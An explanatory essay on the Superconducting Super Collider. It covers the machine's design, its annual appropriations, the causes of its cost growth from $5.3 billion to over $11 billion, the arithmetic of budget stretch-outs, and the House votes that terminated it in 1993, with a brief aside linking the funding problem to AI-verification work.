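# The Superconducting Super Collider and the risk of paying for indivisible projects one year at a time

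## What the Super Collider was and how Congress paid for it

The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) was a particle accelerator that the United States began building in Ellis County, Texas, about 30 miles south of Dallas. It would have been the largest and most powerful in the world. Congress ended the project in October 1993, before the collider was finished, when the federal government and Texas had spent about $2 billion on it. Congress had decided each year how much money to give the project, as it does for most of what federal agencies do, although the collider could do no physics until it was complete. Any public project that needs several years of funding before it is useful can run into the same trouble. This may include some work on AI safety, such as developing the technical means to check that states and companies keep to an agreement about AI.

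### The machine

A collider fires two beams of particles at each other. The Super Collider was designed to collide protons, which sit in the nucleus of every atom. When two protons collide at high enough energy, part of that energy turns into new particles. Many last only millionths or billionths of a second, and detectors around the collision point record the debris. Heavier particles take more energy to make, so physicists have needed larger and larger machines. The Congressional Research Service's *Superconducting Super Collider*, a 1987 brief for members of Congress, described the growth from a cyclotron the size of a breadbox, which Ernest Lawrence invented in 1930, to a ring about as long as the Capital Beltway around Washington.

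Physicists measure these energies in electron volts. One electron volt is the energy an electron gains when it moves through a potential difference of one volt, and a TeV is a trillion electron volts. Each SSC beam was to reach 20 TeV, for a total of 40 TeV in a head-on collision. The most powerful American machine then running, the Tevatron at Fermilab in Illinois, had beams of 0.9 TeV.

No single accelerator can take a proton from rest to 20 trillion electron volts, so the design used a chain of them, which the Department of Energy's *FY 1994 Congressional Budget Request* describes. A straight accelerator would bring the protons to 600 million electron volts, and three boosters would then raise them to 11 billion, 200 billion and 2 trillion. At 2 trillion, about twice the energy of protons in the Tevatron, they would enter the main machine. It had two rings, one above the other in a single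 tunnel about 54 miles around, with the beams running in opposite directions. Filling the rings would take about seventy minutes, and accelerating the protons to full energy would take another twenty-five. The beams could then collide for about a day before the operators had to refill the rings.

The faster protons travel, the harder it is to bend their path, so the collider needed a long ring and many magnets, with some 8,500 dipoles to steer the beam and nearly 2,000 quadrupoles to focus it. The magnets were by far the most expensive technical part of the project. They were called "superconducting" because their coils would carry current without resistance when cooled by liquid helium to about four degrees above absolute zero. The Congressional Research Service explained that the electricity bill for ordinary magnets would have been prohibitive. Two large general-purpose detectors, each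 developed by a separate collaboration of scientists, were to record the collisions.

Physicists wanted the Super Collider because of gaps in the Standard Model, the theory that describes matter as made of two families of particles (quarks and leptons) and the forces between them. The theory works extremely well, but it rests on many arbitrary assumptions, and in the 1980s nobody had shown by experiment where particles get their mass. The Department of Energy also hoped to find new quarks and leptons, new force-carrying particles and perhaps some structure inside quarks.

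Only a fraction of the 40 TeV in each SSC collision would have gone into the interaction that physicists cared about, because a proton's energy is divided among the smaller particles inside it. Webre (1988), in *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, put the SSC's useful reach at 3 to 4 TeV, against roughly 0.3 TeV for the Tevatron. The phenomena that physicists most wanted to explain lay at up to about 1 TeV, well within the SSC's reach. CERN, the European physics laboratory in Geneva, was considering a smaller Large Hadron Collider with a reach of 1 to 1.5 TeV. Webre thought this was enough for the same questions, but the collider depended on magnets stronger than any that yet existed.

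Nobody expected the collider's results to have a practical use in the near term. The intended benefit was knowledge, which the collider would begin to produce only once its beams were running.

### The timeline

In 1983 a panel of physicists advising the Department of Energy recommended a proton collider with beams of 10 to 20 TeV, and the department began preliminary research. President Reagan approved the project on 30 January 1987. On 10 November 1988, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 1990 Congressional Budget Request*, the department announced Texas as its preferred site, out of finalists in seven states, and it confirmed the choice in January 1989. Construction money first came in the 1990 budget. In January 1991 the department published the project's baseline, the official cost and schedule against which everyone would measure it: $8.25 billion, with completion in 1999. By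 July 1993 about a fifth of the work was complete, and estimates of the final cost had risen to between $10 billion and $11 billion, as the Department of Energy's *FY 1995 Congressional Budget Request* later reported. Congress voted to terminate the project that October, after the spending of about $2 billion that GAO's *Federal Research* (1994) records. (GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, was then the General Accounting Office and is now the Government Accountability Office.)

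### Who did what

The Department of Energy owned the project. It asked Congress for the money, set the baseline, negotiated with Texas and foreign governments, and oversaw the work through a project office that never had more than about a hundred staff.

Universities Research Association (URA), a non-profit consortium that in 1987 had 55 American research universities and one Canadian one as members, was responsible for building the collider. URA had led the design work since 1984, and in January 1989 it won the contract to manage and operate the whole laboratory, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 1991 Congressional Budget Request*. It hired General Dynamics and Westinghouse to develop the dipoles, Babcock & Wilcox to develop the quadrupoles, and a team of construction firms to handle the tunnels and buildings. URA could call on the technical talent that the project needed. But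 according to Rezendes (1993), in GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*, it lacked the corporate systems for running something so large and had to develop them while the work went on.

Texas supplied the land and promised $1 billion. Under the baseline, the federal government would pay about $5.6 billion of the $8.25 billion cost, which left roughly $1.7 billion for the Department of Energy to find abroad, chiefly in Japan. Under the plan in the department's *FY 1992 Congressional Budget Request*, the state and the department would also settle Texas's exact contribution year by year.

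### How the money reached the project

Federal spending normally requires two kinds of law. An authorization creates or permits a programme without funding it, and an appropriation lets an agency commit money. Most appropriations cover one fiscal year, which runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends. In its requests, the Department of Energy cited only its founding law, the Department of Energy Organization Act of 1977, as authorization for the collider. It cited no law that fixed a total for the SSC or committed later Congresses to finishing it. The project therefore depended on appropriations, which Congress debated again each year.

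The money travelled in the energy and water development bill, which also pays for federal dams and harbours. The steps came in this order:

1. The President sent Congress a budget, with the department's request for the SSC inside it.
2. The House appropriations subcommittee on energy and water drafted a bill, the full Appropriations Committee approved or amended it, and the House voted.
3. The Senate's subcommittee, committee and full chamber did the same with their own version.
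4. A conference of members from both chambers settled the differences.
5. Both chambers voted on the agreed text, and the President signed it.

The project could lose money at any of these steps, or be dropped from the bill altogether. For 1989 the department wanted $363 million, which would have started construction. Charles, in *Energy Dept. Faces Battle on SSC*, reported an aide's remark that Tom Bevill, who chaired the House subcommittee, "doesn't know where the money is going to come from". Congress gave $100 million, none of it for construction. Two years later, negotiators cut $75 million at the conference stage, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 1993 Congressional Budget Request*. Funding could still be cut after the bill was signed. In 1990 the project lost several million dollars more to across-the-board reductions, including a sequester, an automatic cut under the deficit-control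 law of the time.

The table compares each year's request with the amount left after such adjustments. Nearly all the figures come from the department's budget requests, which restate earlier years once the cuts are known. The figures for the 1988 and 1989 requests come from the Congressional Research Service and Charles.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ million) | Appropriated, after adjustments ($ million) | Of which construction ($ million) |
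|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 35.0 | 33.0 | 0 |
| 1989 | 363.0 | 98.1 | 0 |
| 1990 | 250.0 | 216.9 | 126.6 |
| 1991 | 317.9 | 241.5 | 93.9 |
| 1992 | 533.7 | 482.6 | 323.8 |
| 1993 | 650.0 | 512.9 | 359.7 |
| 1994 | 640.0 | 640.0 (for termination) | 0 |

Congress appropriated just under $1.6 billion from 1988 to 1993. About $80 million had gone into research before 1988, and Texas had contributed about $500 million by the end. GAO's *Texas's Collider Claim* (1994) reports that the Department of Energy accepted the Texas figure. Together, these sums account for the commonly cited total of about $2 billion.

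In each of those six years the project got less than the department had requested, and over the whole period it got about 74 percent of the total request. Nearly half of the shortfall came in 1989, when Congress declined to start construction, so the average makes the later years look somewhat worse than they were. But federal construction money fell in 1991, the second year of building, and a $149 million contribution from Texas helped keep the work going. For 1994, the last row, Congress gave the department the full $640 million it had requested but told it to spend the money on shutting the project down.

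### Incremental funding and full funding

Budget specialists call this way of paying incremental funding. Congress approves only part of a project's cost at a time, and that part would be unusable without later money. The Department of Energy's request for 1992 put the federal share of construction at $3.76 billion, of which past appropriations and that year's request covered $0.59 billion. The department listed the remaining $3.17 billion, or 84 percent, as an "unappropriated balance". That money depended on votes that Congress had not yet taken, many of them by members not yet elected. In its first request for construction money, the department had already warned that it might have to revise its cost projections if Congress departed from the schedule of appropriations they assumed.

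The alternative is full funding. Congress approves, before work starts, enough money to finish a project or a useful segment of it, meaning a stage that is worth its cost even if nothing more ever follows. The definition in the Cyclopedia of Congressional Budget Law's *Full Funding*, which comes from GAO's 2005 glossary, adds that the timing of the agency's actual commitments does not matter. A ship may take six years to build and the navy may sign contracts in each of them, but if the first year's law covers the whole estimated cost, Congress has fully funded the ship. (The phrase has a second, looser sense in Washington, where people call a programme "fully funded" if its appropriation matches the authorized amount. A project can pass that test every year and still be nowhere near paid for.)

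Full funding changes when Congress has to provide the total, but it does not make a project cheaper or its estimate more accurate. For the SSC as planned in 1991, Congress would have had to find the $5.6 billion federal share at the outset instead of $242 million for that year.

### Lumpy and indivisible

Two features of the collider made it awkward for a yearly budget, and people often run them together.

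First, the project was lumpy, meaning that it needed money in large, uneven amounts instead of a steady yearly flow. Under the baseline plan, total funding from all sources was to climb from $33 million in 1988 to $1.3 billion in 1996, nearly double the twelve-year average of about $690 million, and then drop to $323 million in 1999. The peak had a good engineering rationale, since most of the magnets had to be produced in the same few years. But a budget committee with a roughly fixed sum to share out can fund such a peak only by giving others less. Webre had estimated in 1988, when the project looked much cheaper, that construction would absorb the equivalent of 13 percent of federal spending on basic research in the physical sciences for five years.

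The collider was also indivisible, meaning it would yield little or none of its intended benefit until it was complete. Indivisibility is separate from how evenly the money is spent. If a town pays for a bridge in ten equal yearly instalments, its spending is smooth, but nobody can cross the river if the council stops after the seventh year. If the town instead resurfaces forty streets in one summer and then none for a decade, its spending is lumpy, but it still gets twenty good streets if the money runs out halfway through.

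Lumpiness makes a project harder to fit into any given year's budget, while indivisibility determines how much is lost if a later year's money doesn't come. A loan or a savings fund might ease the budgeting problem without reducing that loss.

The SSC had both, and it was almost completely indivisible. A beam has to go all the way round, so a ring with nine-tenths of its magnets would have produced no collisions. Some benefits did not require the whole machine. Manufacturers learned about making superconducting magnets, and the 200-billion-volt booster was to supply test beams for detector parts. But the department had justified the machine by the research it would allow at 40 TeV, which required the boosters, both rings, the refrigeration and at least one detector working together.

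## How the estimate passed $11 billion, and what yearly funding added

The collider's expected cost more than doubled, from $5.3 billion in 1987 to over $11 billion in 1993. The table breaks down the increase. The amounts are in current dollars, meaning that each year's work is counted at the prices expected for that year.

| Step | Change ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, 1987 | | 5.3 |
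| Revised estimate, January 1989 | +0.6 | 5.9 |
| Redesign and more realistic prices, up to the baseline of January 1991 | +2.35 | 8.25 |
| Costs that the department had left out of the baseline | +1.25 | 9.5 |
| Stretch-out proposed in April 1993 | +1.6 to 2.4 | 11.1 to 11.9 |
| Likely overruns, June 1993 | up to +0.6 | up to 12.5 |

The last row reads "up to" because the baseline already included a reserve for surprises, which might have absorbed some or all of the overruns. Only the stretch-out row, which covers lengthening the schedule to fit lower yearly budgets, comes directly from how the government funded the project, although the earlier rows include some effects of delay.

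### The first estimate

The 1987 estimate was based on a design that the SSC Central Design Group, a team of accelerator physicists, had produced the year before. The estimate was $4.4 billion at 1988 prices, or $5.3 billion with expected inflation over nine years of spending. In the department's breakdown, which Webre reproduced in 1988, construction accounted for $3.2 billion. That included $1.1 billion for magnets, $0.6 billion for the tunnel and buildings, and $565 million for contingency, a reserve for unforeseen costs. The detectors accounted for another $0.7 billion, and research and start-up for the remaining $0.45 billion.

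Webre doubted the figure, reviewed each component, and found that the detectors could cost about $450 million more than planned and the magnets $270 million more, which gave a range of $4.5 billion to $5.1 billion at 1988 prices. The magnet figures depended on manufacturing gains nobody had yet achieved. For example, the department assumed that factories would reject only one finished magnet in 200, although only two of its first eight prototype dipoles had worked even partially.

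Webre also tried a cruder test. The four accelerators that the department had completed in the 1980s overran their budgets by an average of 46 percent, and a similar overrun would take the SSC to $6.4 billion. The sample was tiny and the results were uneven. Two of the four came in at or near their budgets, while the Energy Saver and Tevatron I, both at Fermilab, rose by 64 and 121 percent. But the Fermilab pair resembled the SSC in technology much more closely than the other two did. With the department's allowance for inflation, $6.4 billion becomes about $7.8 billion in current dollars, fairly close to the $8.25 billion that the department adopted as its baseline more than two years later.

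### The redesign of 1989–90

By January 1989 the department was giving a "firm" figure of $5.9 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The reason for the increase is not entirely clear. Physics Today's *Trying Times*, a news report from January 1990, attributed the difference to detectors and start-up costs, but the $4.4 billion in Webre's breakdown already included both. Delay probably explains some of the increase, because Congress had declined to fund construction in 1989, and each year of delay adds a year of inflation to everything the builders have not yet bought.

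A much larger increase followed when URA's new laboratory in Texas reviewed the design. The Central Design Group had kept the price down by choosing a narrow beam pipe, 4 centimetres across, and by feeding protons into the main rings at 1 TeV, about the energy of the Tevatron. Both choices left little room for error. While the rings filled, each proton would have to make about ten million laps without hitting the wall of the pipe. Small flaws in the magnets' fields would disturb a proton more the farther it strayed from the centre.

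By 1989 physicists had tested prototype magnets extensively and could simulate the path of a single proton over millions of laps. The laboratory decided to widen the pipe to 5 centimetres and double the injection energy to 2 TeV. It also shortened the dipoles because of problems with the prototypes, so it needed more of them and a ring of 54 miles instead of 53.

Physics Today put the wider pipe and the matching changes to the magnets at $300 million, the stronger injector at $288 million, and the bypass tunnels at $230 million. The bypasses would let the beam travel around a detector while scientists worked on it. These items add up to $818 million, but the total estimate rose by $1.3 billion, to $7.2 billion. Much of the rest came from more realistic figures for labour and for the profits that magnet manufacturers would expect. Physics Today also reported that earlier estimates had assumed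 inflation of under 2 percent a year, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 6 percent that Webre gave for construction.

The department's leaders resisted at first. W. Henson Moore, the deputy secretary, told the managers that they would build the collider for $5.9 billion or not at all. A few months later he was quoting about $8 billion. Riordan (2016), a physicist and historian of the project, puts the cost of reducing the design's risks at roughly $2 billion. Wolfgang Panofsky, a senior Stanford physicist, suggested saving several hundred million dollars by building a slightly less powerful machine, but an advisory panel kept the full energy of 40 TeV.

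The January 1991 baseline completed the revision. According to GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993), it included $2.04 billion for magnets at 1990 prices and $1.28 billion for inflation across the whole project. Contingency was $843 million, or 10 percent of the total, down from 13 percent in the first estimate, even though the department had just faced about $2 billion in unexpected costs.

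Yearly funding had little to do with the redesign. If Congress had appropriated the entire $5.3 billion in 1987, it would have paid for a design that the builders soon judged too risky.

### Costs outside the baseline

The $8.25 billion did not cover everything that the collider needed. In testimony to Congress in June 1993, Rezendes listed $1,246 million that the department had left out because it expected the money to come from outside the SSC's construction budget:

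- $543 million for the detectors, mostly from foreign countries and from sources that nobody had yet identified
- about $400 million to run the four smaller accelerators before the main rings were ready, from the department's general programme for high-energy physics
- $125 million for infrastructure and general support, from Texas
- $118 million for the department's own project office up to 1999
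- $60 million for land, from Texas

About $600 million of this was federal money under other headings. Department officials replied that they had always left such items out of their accelerator estimates, and that their baseline report had disclosed examples. GAO had objected to the practice in 1986 because it made it hard for Congress to judge whether it could afford a project. These costs were not new, since the collider had also needed land and a project office in 1987, so comparing $5.3 billion with $11 billion overstates how much the project's cost grew.

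The detectors were the biggest gap in the estimate. Their designers expected the two large ones to cost about $1.1 billion, but the baseline contained $596 million for detectors. The department planned to stay within the budget by dropping or postponing parts of the machine, a strategy it called "build-to-cost". One option was to postpone an entire detector. Physicists wanted two so that they could use each to confirm discoveries made with the other, and installing the second one later might have shut the collider down for as long as two years. A bypass tunnel to limit the disruption would have cost another $50 million to $150 million. GAO concluded that build-to-cost mostly postponed spending until after the official end of construction.

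### Overruns and unreliable accounts

Some of the early work was also running over budget. By August 1992, the construction firms in charge of the tunnels and buildings had spent $47 million, or 51 percent, more than budgeted for the work they had completed, and they were 19 percent behind schedule. At GAO's request, the department projected this trend to the end of the $1.25 billion contract and got an overrun of about $630 million. The same method gave projected overruns of 25 percent for the main dipole contract and 37 percent for the quadrupoles.

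Some of the cost increases had mundane causes. Estimators had left two buildings out of the budget for one test facility and two out of the budget for another, and construction workers struck an artesian spring at a third. The combined estimate for the three facilities rose from $18.1 million to $25.8 million.

The department objected that it was too early to project trends, since the contractors had spent only about a fifth of their budgets or less. It also said that changes to the construction contract would hold the overrun to a small fraction of $630 million. *Pessimistic Report Issued by GAO on SSC* (1993), in the American Institute of Physics policy bulletin FYI, reports that the department strongly disputed GAO's findings in general. Rezendes (1993), in *Superconducting Super Collider Cost and Schedule*, responded by citing a Defense Department study of more than 400 military programmes,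 which found that cumulative cost performance did not improve in any of them between 15 and 85 percent completion. But the SSC's construction contract, which produced by far the largest projected overrun, was only 11 percent complete, so the study does not quite answer the objection.

The first five tunnel contracts came in a total of $31 million below the baseline, and URA hoped to save $58 million on all ten. It then found that it needed another $56 million for shafts and cooling systems.

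The project's accounts were too unreliable to settle the argument. URA's contract of January 1989 required it to set up a cost and schedule control system, which compares the work planned with the work completed and the money spent. In GAO's invented example, a crew plans to dig 10,000 feet of tunnel in a month for $10 million but digs 7,000 feet for $8 million. It has completed $7 million worth of work, so it is $3 million behind schedule and $1 million over budget. A manager who looked only at spending would see $8 million against a budget of $10 million and might think the job was going well.

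URA gave this system low priority, partly because it was still revising its list of tasks, and began training managers to use it only in May 1992. When URA sent a complete report to the department in January 1993, it warned that the numbers were inaccurate and unfit for analysis. For example, staff had charged work on magnets and accelerators to the management accounts, so recorded management costs for 1991 were 89 percent above the baseline. By late June 1993, nearly four and a half years after URA won the contract, the system still could not produce a reliable estimate of the final cost.

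People had complained about the project's records from early on. Robert Hunter, who ran the department's research office until October 1989, told Physics Today that the laboratory never supplied its spending rates or a schedule of milestones. Roy Schwitters, the laboratory's director, called this nonsense. GAO's auditors also complained that the department and URA insisted on having internal review staff present at interviews with employees, who might otherwise have spoken more freely.

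Riordan blames a succession of temporary or ineffectual project managers, and friction between the physicists and the engineers the laboratory recruited from the defence industry. Unlike the physicists, the engineers were used to the formal cost controls that were standard on large military projects. John Rees became project manager in 1992 and helped get the cost-control system running, but by then the project had a reputation in Congress for being out of control.

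Poor records also made the contingency fund look healthier than it was. By June 1993, the department had approved the use of only $48 million of the $843 million. But URA had a separate reserve, which was supposed to cover overruns with savings from elsewhere in the project. Rezendes found that this reserve was $75 million in deficit after counting changes that URA had not yet recorded, and the department's fund would have to cover the shortfall. URA had also signed magnet contracts in July 1991 for $117 million more than the baseline allowed. It only began recording the extra cost in April 1993, because it had expected competition between manufacturers to save the money later.

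In June 1993 URA gave GAO documents that listed potential cost increases of about $2 billion. Officials called the documents very preliminary and said that about $600 million was more realistic, not counting any stretch-out of the schedule. Underestimated labour at URA made up about $200 million of the increases. If the $48 million, the $75 million and the $600 million did not overlap, the contingency fund would have had about $120 million left for the remaining four-fifths of the project, which included mass-producing the magnets and installing them in the tunnel. Officials hoped for savings of up to $200 million, which GAO had not verified.

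### How a stretch-out raises the cost

In April 1993, just as spending was due to peak, the President asked for $640 million for 1994 and planned to provide less in each of the next three years, rising from $551 million in 1995 to $591 million in 1997. The budget would then jump to $812 million in 1998. The department estimated that these lower amounts would delay completion by three years and add about $2 billion, give or take 20 percent. GAO's *Super Collider* (1993) added the low end of that range, $1.6 billion, to the baseline and the omitted costs, and concluded that the total would exceed $11 billion, although nobody could estimate it reliably.

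Spending less each year can raise the total because some costs depend on how long construction takes. The laboratory had to pay for managers, guards and electricity every month, however many magnets it installed, so a three-year delay would add three years of these bills. Inflation makes the problem worse. A budget fixed in dollars buys less each year, and because overhead rises with prices, the buying power left for construction falls even faster.

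The extra cost can be larger than the original cut. For 1993 the project received $133 million less than the baseline plan required. The department's project director estimated that this would add about $50 million to the total if Congress restored the money in 1994. If Congress did not, it would add $200 million and delay completion by about six months. The department's rule of thumb was that a one-year delay cost about $400 million.

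The SSC Laboratory also estimated the effects of a permanent cap on federal funding. At $650 million a year, the collider would take 18 months longer than under the baseline and cost $570 million more. At $550 million a year, the laboratory concluded that it could not finish the collider, because overhead and inflation would consume most of the money after 2000.

A simple formula shows how a project can get stuck like this:

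work done in year t = B/(1 + i)^t − F

Here B is the yearly budget in dollars, i is the inflation rate, and F is the yearly overhead at today's prices. Dividing B by (1 + i)^t converts the budget for year t into today's prices, and subtracting F leaves the amount available for construction. Once inflation has reduced the budget's buying power to F, construction stops, even though the government still pays B every year.

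Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project has $4,000 million of work left and overhead of $250 million a year, both at today's prices, and that inflation is 4 percent. With a budget of $1,000 million a year, the first year's money is worth $962 million at today's prices, which leaves $712 million for work after overhead. Inflation reduces that to $675 million in the second year, and the project finishes in year 7. The table shows what happens with smaller budgets.

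| Yearly budget ($ million) | Year of completion | Total spent ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | about 6,500 |
| 800 | 11 | about 8,000 |
| 700 | 15 | about 10,300 |
| 600 | never | 13,200 by year 22 |

Cutting the annual budget from $1 billion to $800 million makes the job take over 50 percent longer and adds about $1.5 billion to the bill. Nearly $900 million of this, at today's prices, is extra overhead. The rest is inflation, which is less of a real loss because tax revenues tend to rise with prices too.

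With $600 million a year, the builders never finish. They do a little less each year and stall after year 22, with about $3,170 million of the work done. To finish, they need more than about $656 million a year. A budget just above that lets them finish in about 24 years, but with slightly less they complete most of the work and then stall.

A department official pointed out to GAO that the laboratory's projections assumed no change in the approach to building the collider. Managers who knew less money was coming could, within limits, restructure the work to fit. The project director agreed, but added that at some level funding would be too low to finish the project. The invented case supports them both. If managers can cut overhead from $250 million to $150 million, the $600 million budget finishes the job in year 13. If Congress instead raises the $600 million budget with inflation, the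 builders finish in year 12. A project gets permanently stuck when a low budget never rises with prices and its managers cannot shrink the organisation to match.

The President's plan provided amounts for 1995 to 1997 near the $550 million at which the laboratory said it could not finish. The laboratory projected a completed collider under the plan only because the project director had told it to assume that it would get whatever it needed after 1998, with completion at the end of 2002. Rezendes observed that this assumption guaranteed the laboratory would find the plan workable. He thought the assumption could prove unrealistic unless the federal deficit fell markedly. If funding stayed at the level of 1995 to 1997, costs might rise indefinitely and the builders might never finish.

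Another of the department's accelerators was completed after its construction was stretched out. GAO's *Opportunity to Improve Management of Major System Acquisitions* (1996) describes the Continuous Electron Beam Accelerator Facility in Virginia, which was to receive $236 million for construction from 1987 to 1991. In the first three years it got $94 million of the planned $155 million, a temporary shortfall of $61 million. The construction schedule grew by three years, and the cost rose by $77 million to $313 million. Department officials said the funding delay was largely responsible. They had an obvious interest in blaming Congress, and one project cannot show what would have happened with full funding on schedule, but overhead and inflation would be expected to raise the cost of a delayed project.

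### How much of the increase came from yearly funding

The stretch-out accounts for $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion of the $5.8 billion to $6.6 billion increase since 1987, or 28 to 36 percent. Excluding the $1.25 billion of omitted costs, on the grounds that they were not really growth, raises its share to between 35 and 45 percent.

Yearly funding also had some effect before 1991. By the time the department set the baseline, the planned completion date had moved from 1996 to 1999, partly because Congress refused to start construction in 1989. The first estimate implies average inflation of about 4.5 percent a year. At that rate, delaying a $5.3 billion project by one year adds roughly $0.25 billion.

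But the $1.6 billion was a projection, and Congress stopped the project before most of the low-budget years arrived. The figure was also rough, since three years of delay at the department's usual $400 million a year would come to only $1.2 billion. And the proposal came from a President who was trying to reduce the deficit. Even a government firmly committed to finishing the collider might have chosen to build it more slowly.

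Yearly funding therefore seems to account for about a third of the increase. Roughly half came from the redesign and more realistic prices, and about a fifth from costs the department had left out. The $600 million of likely overruns would come on top of this, and officials attributed them largely to underestimates in the baseline.

Yearly funding may also have encouraged the department to start with a low estimate, though the effect is hard to measure. GAO noted that an agency can more easily ask for $100 million for one year than for a full cost of over $1 billion. In GAO's *Incremental Funding of Capital Asset Acquisitions* (2001), defence and budget officials said that incremental funding gives agencies an incentive to "low ball" the first figure. But an agency that has to request the whole cost at once also has a reason to understate it. The Navy's ships regularly went over budget even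 though Congress normally funded them in full.

In January 1993 James Watkins, the outgoing energy secretary, recommended that Congress appropriate the entire remaining federal cost, $5.5 billion, in the 1994 budget, so that the builders could finish on schedule even if foreign contributions never came. GAO replied that even this might not be enough. The contractors were already over budget, and URA did not yet have accounts that could show how much more the collider would cost.

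## How support was lost between 1989 and 1993

Congress never took up Watkins's proposal to appropriate the rest of the money at once, so in 1993 the collider again needed a majority in each chamber, as it had every year since 1989. The House had voted to start construction by a margin of 237 votes in June 1989, but in October 1993 it voted against the collider by a margin of 139.

### A new majority every year

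A member who wanted to stop the collider could offer an amendment to strike its money from the energy and water bill, and the amendment needed only a simple majority to pass. Opponents who lost could try again the following summer. Dennis Eckart, an Ohio Democrat, led attempts in the House in 1989 and 1992. Dale Bumpers, an Arkansas Democrat, tried in the Senate in 1991, 1992 and 1993.

The collider's supporters had to win the funding votes every year. Suppose the project had a 95 percent chance of surviving each year's votes, independent of the other years. Its chance of surviving all ten construction budgets from 1990 to 1999 would have been 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. The stretch-out that the President proposed in April 1993 added three more budgets, which would have lowered the chance to 51 percent. The real votes were not independent, since most members vote as they did last time.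 That makes a long run of victories more likely than this calculation suggests, but it also makes a lost majority hard to win back. Annual votes would also have continued after construction, because the laboratory would have needed money to operate. Milner, a physicist who worked at the laboratory, put the number of annual votes that such a project faces at 20 in his letter *Issues that pushed the SSC's demise* (2017).

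The House tried once, in May 1990, to give the project a firmer legal footing. It passed an authorization bill by 309 to 109, according to *101st Congress > House > Vote 453* on Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls. The bill evidently never became law, since the department's later requests did not cite it.

The collider could survive a House vote against it. If the House cut the funding and the Senate kept it, a conference committee settled the difference, and members then had to vote on a single bill that also funded dams and harbours in their own districts. A few conferees who wanted the collider could therefore prevail over a House majority, as happened in 1992.

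The table lists the votes that dealt directly with the collider. The Senate formally voted on whether to "table" the amendment against the project, which means killing it without a vote on its substance.

| Date | Chamber | For the collider | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 June 1989 | House | 330 | 93 | Construction money kept |
| 10 July 1991 | Senate | 62 | 37 | Money kept |
| 17 June 1992 | House | 181 | 232 | Money struck, except for shutdown costs |
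| 3 August 1992 | Senate | 62 | 32 | Money kept |
| 24 June 1993 | House | 141 | 280 | Money struck, except for shutdown costs |
| 30 September 1993 | Senate | 57 | 42 | Money kept |
| 19 October 1993 | House | 143 | 282 | House conferees told to end the project |

Published accounts differ on two of these counts. Riordan gives the 1989 vote as 331 to 92, but Voteview and a Los Angeles Times report from the time, *House Approves Money to Build Super Collider*, give 330 to 93. For June 1993, Voteview has 280 to 141, while the American Institute of Physics' *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993) has 280 to 150, although the institute used 280 to 141 that October. The majority was large either way. For the decisive vote of 19 October, Voteview's tally of 282 to 143 matches the institute's list of names.

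### The first defeat, June 1992

The House still backed the project by 87 votes in 1991, a much smaller margin than two years earlier. In June 1992 its Appropriations Committee turned down President Bush's request for $650 million but recommended $484 million, about the same as the year before, and praised the collider at length. A few days before the floor vote, opponents from both parties counted fewer than 200 votes on their side, but they got 232. Physics Today's *Victim of House Budget Balancing War, SSC Now Faces Uncertain Fate* (1992) reported that the margin surprised both camps.

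At the time, members attributed the vote to the budget deficit. A constitutional amendment to require a balanced budget had just failed in the House by nine votes, and the energy and water bill was the first appropriations bill to reach the floor afterwards. The collider was its most conspicuous item. Leon Panetta, who chaired the House Budget Committee and voted against the project, argued that members wanted to show they could deal with the deficit without an amendment. Joe Barton, whose district included the site, was one of the two Texans who had led the campaign for the amendment. He said that members "wanted a budget scalp they could take home". Physics Today later wrote that some members were also retaliating against Texans who had refused to support aid to Los Angeles after that year's riots.

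The Senate restored the money in August, and the House-Senate conference settled on $517 million. Congressional staff had predicted that the project would do well in conference because most conferees would come from the appropriations subcommittees that had always supported it. Jim Slattery, a Kansas Democrat and a leader of the opposition, complained that none of the conferees had voted with the House majority. The conference also gave the collider $33 million more than the House committee had proposed before the House voted to end the project. The American Institute of Physics' *House Passes SSC Funding Bill; SSC Opponents Outraged* (1992) quotes several members who were furious about this. But on 17 September the House refused to send the bill back to conference and then passed it by 245 to 143.

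Three months after voting to kill the collider, the House agreed to fund it. Veggeberg's *Aggressive Promotional Blitz Aims To Shake SSC's Pork Barrel Image* reports that dozens of physicists had come to Congress to lobby for it. Members also faced a different choice. In June they could strike the collider and keep the rest of the bill, but in September they could reject the collider only by delaying the whole bill.

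### The revolt of 1993

By the following June the project was weaker. President Clinton's proposed energy tax had just collapsed, which increased the pressure to cut spending. The department had announced the three-year delay and the extra $2 billion in April, and a House hearing on questionable expenses was due within weeks. The American Institute of Physics' *Key Subcommittee Recommends $620 Million for SSC; Outlook Uncertain* (1993) pointed out that Texas had elected a second Republican senator, so a Democratic president had less to gain by fighting for the project. On 24 June the House passed Slattery's amendment to end the collider by nearly three times the 1992 margin.

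Having learned from the previous year, Slattery and the New York Republican Sherwood Boehlert, with 115 colleagues, asked the Speaker, Thomas Foley, on 9 August to appoint some opponents of the collider to the conference. In early October the institute's *Battle Over SSC in House Heating Up* (1993) predicted that Foley would refuse. The Senate had meanwhile voted to keep the project, though ten more senators voted against it than in 1992. The conference met without the opponents and gave the collider the full $640 million the administration had requested.

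The House took up the result on 19 October. The American Institute of Physics' *Back to the Precipice* (1993) describes the manoeuvres:

1. John Myers, an Indiana Republican who supported the collider, moved to send the bill back to the conference without saying what the conferees should change.
2. Myers then asked the House to end debate on this motion and rule out amendments. The House refused, by 264 to 159.
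3. Slattery was now free to offer a different version, which sent the bill back with instructions to terminate the collider. The House adopted it by 282 to 143.

This procedure again separated the collider from the dams and harbours. Members could reject the project and still expect the rest of the bill to pass, perhaps within days. Supporters were also short of time, because the new fiscal year had begun on 1 October and the department had about one day of stopgap funding left.

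J. Bennett Johnston, the Louisiana Democrat who handled the bill in the Senate and was the collider's strongest supporter there, conceded the point that evening, saying, "The House was wrong, but they have a right to be wrong." On 21 October the conferees met for two hours, this time with Slattery and Boehlert in the room. They ended the project, though some people in Washington had still expected a compromise, and redirected the $640 million to closing it down, with up to 90 days of termination pay for full-time staff, according to the American Institute of Physics' *It's Over* (1993). The institute put the number of jobs affected nationwide at about 15,000.

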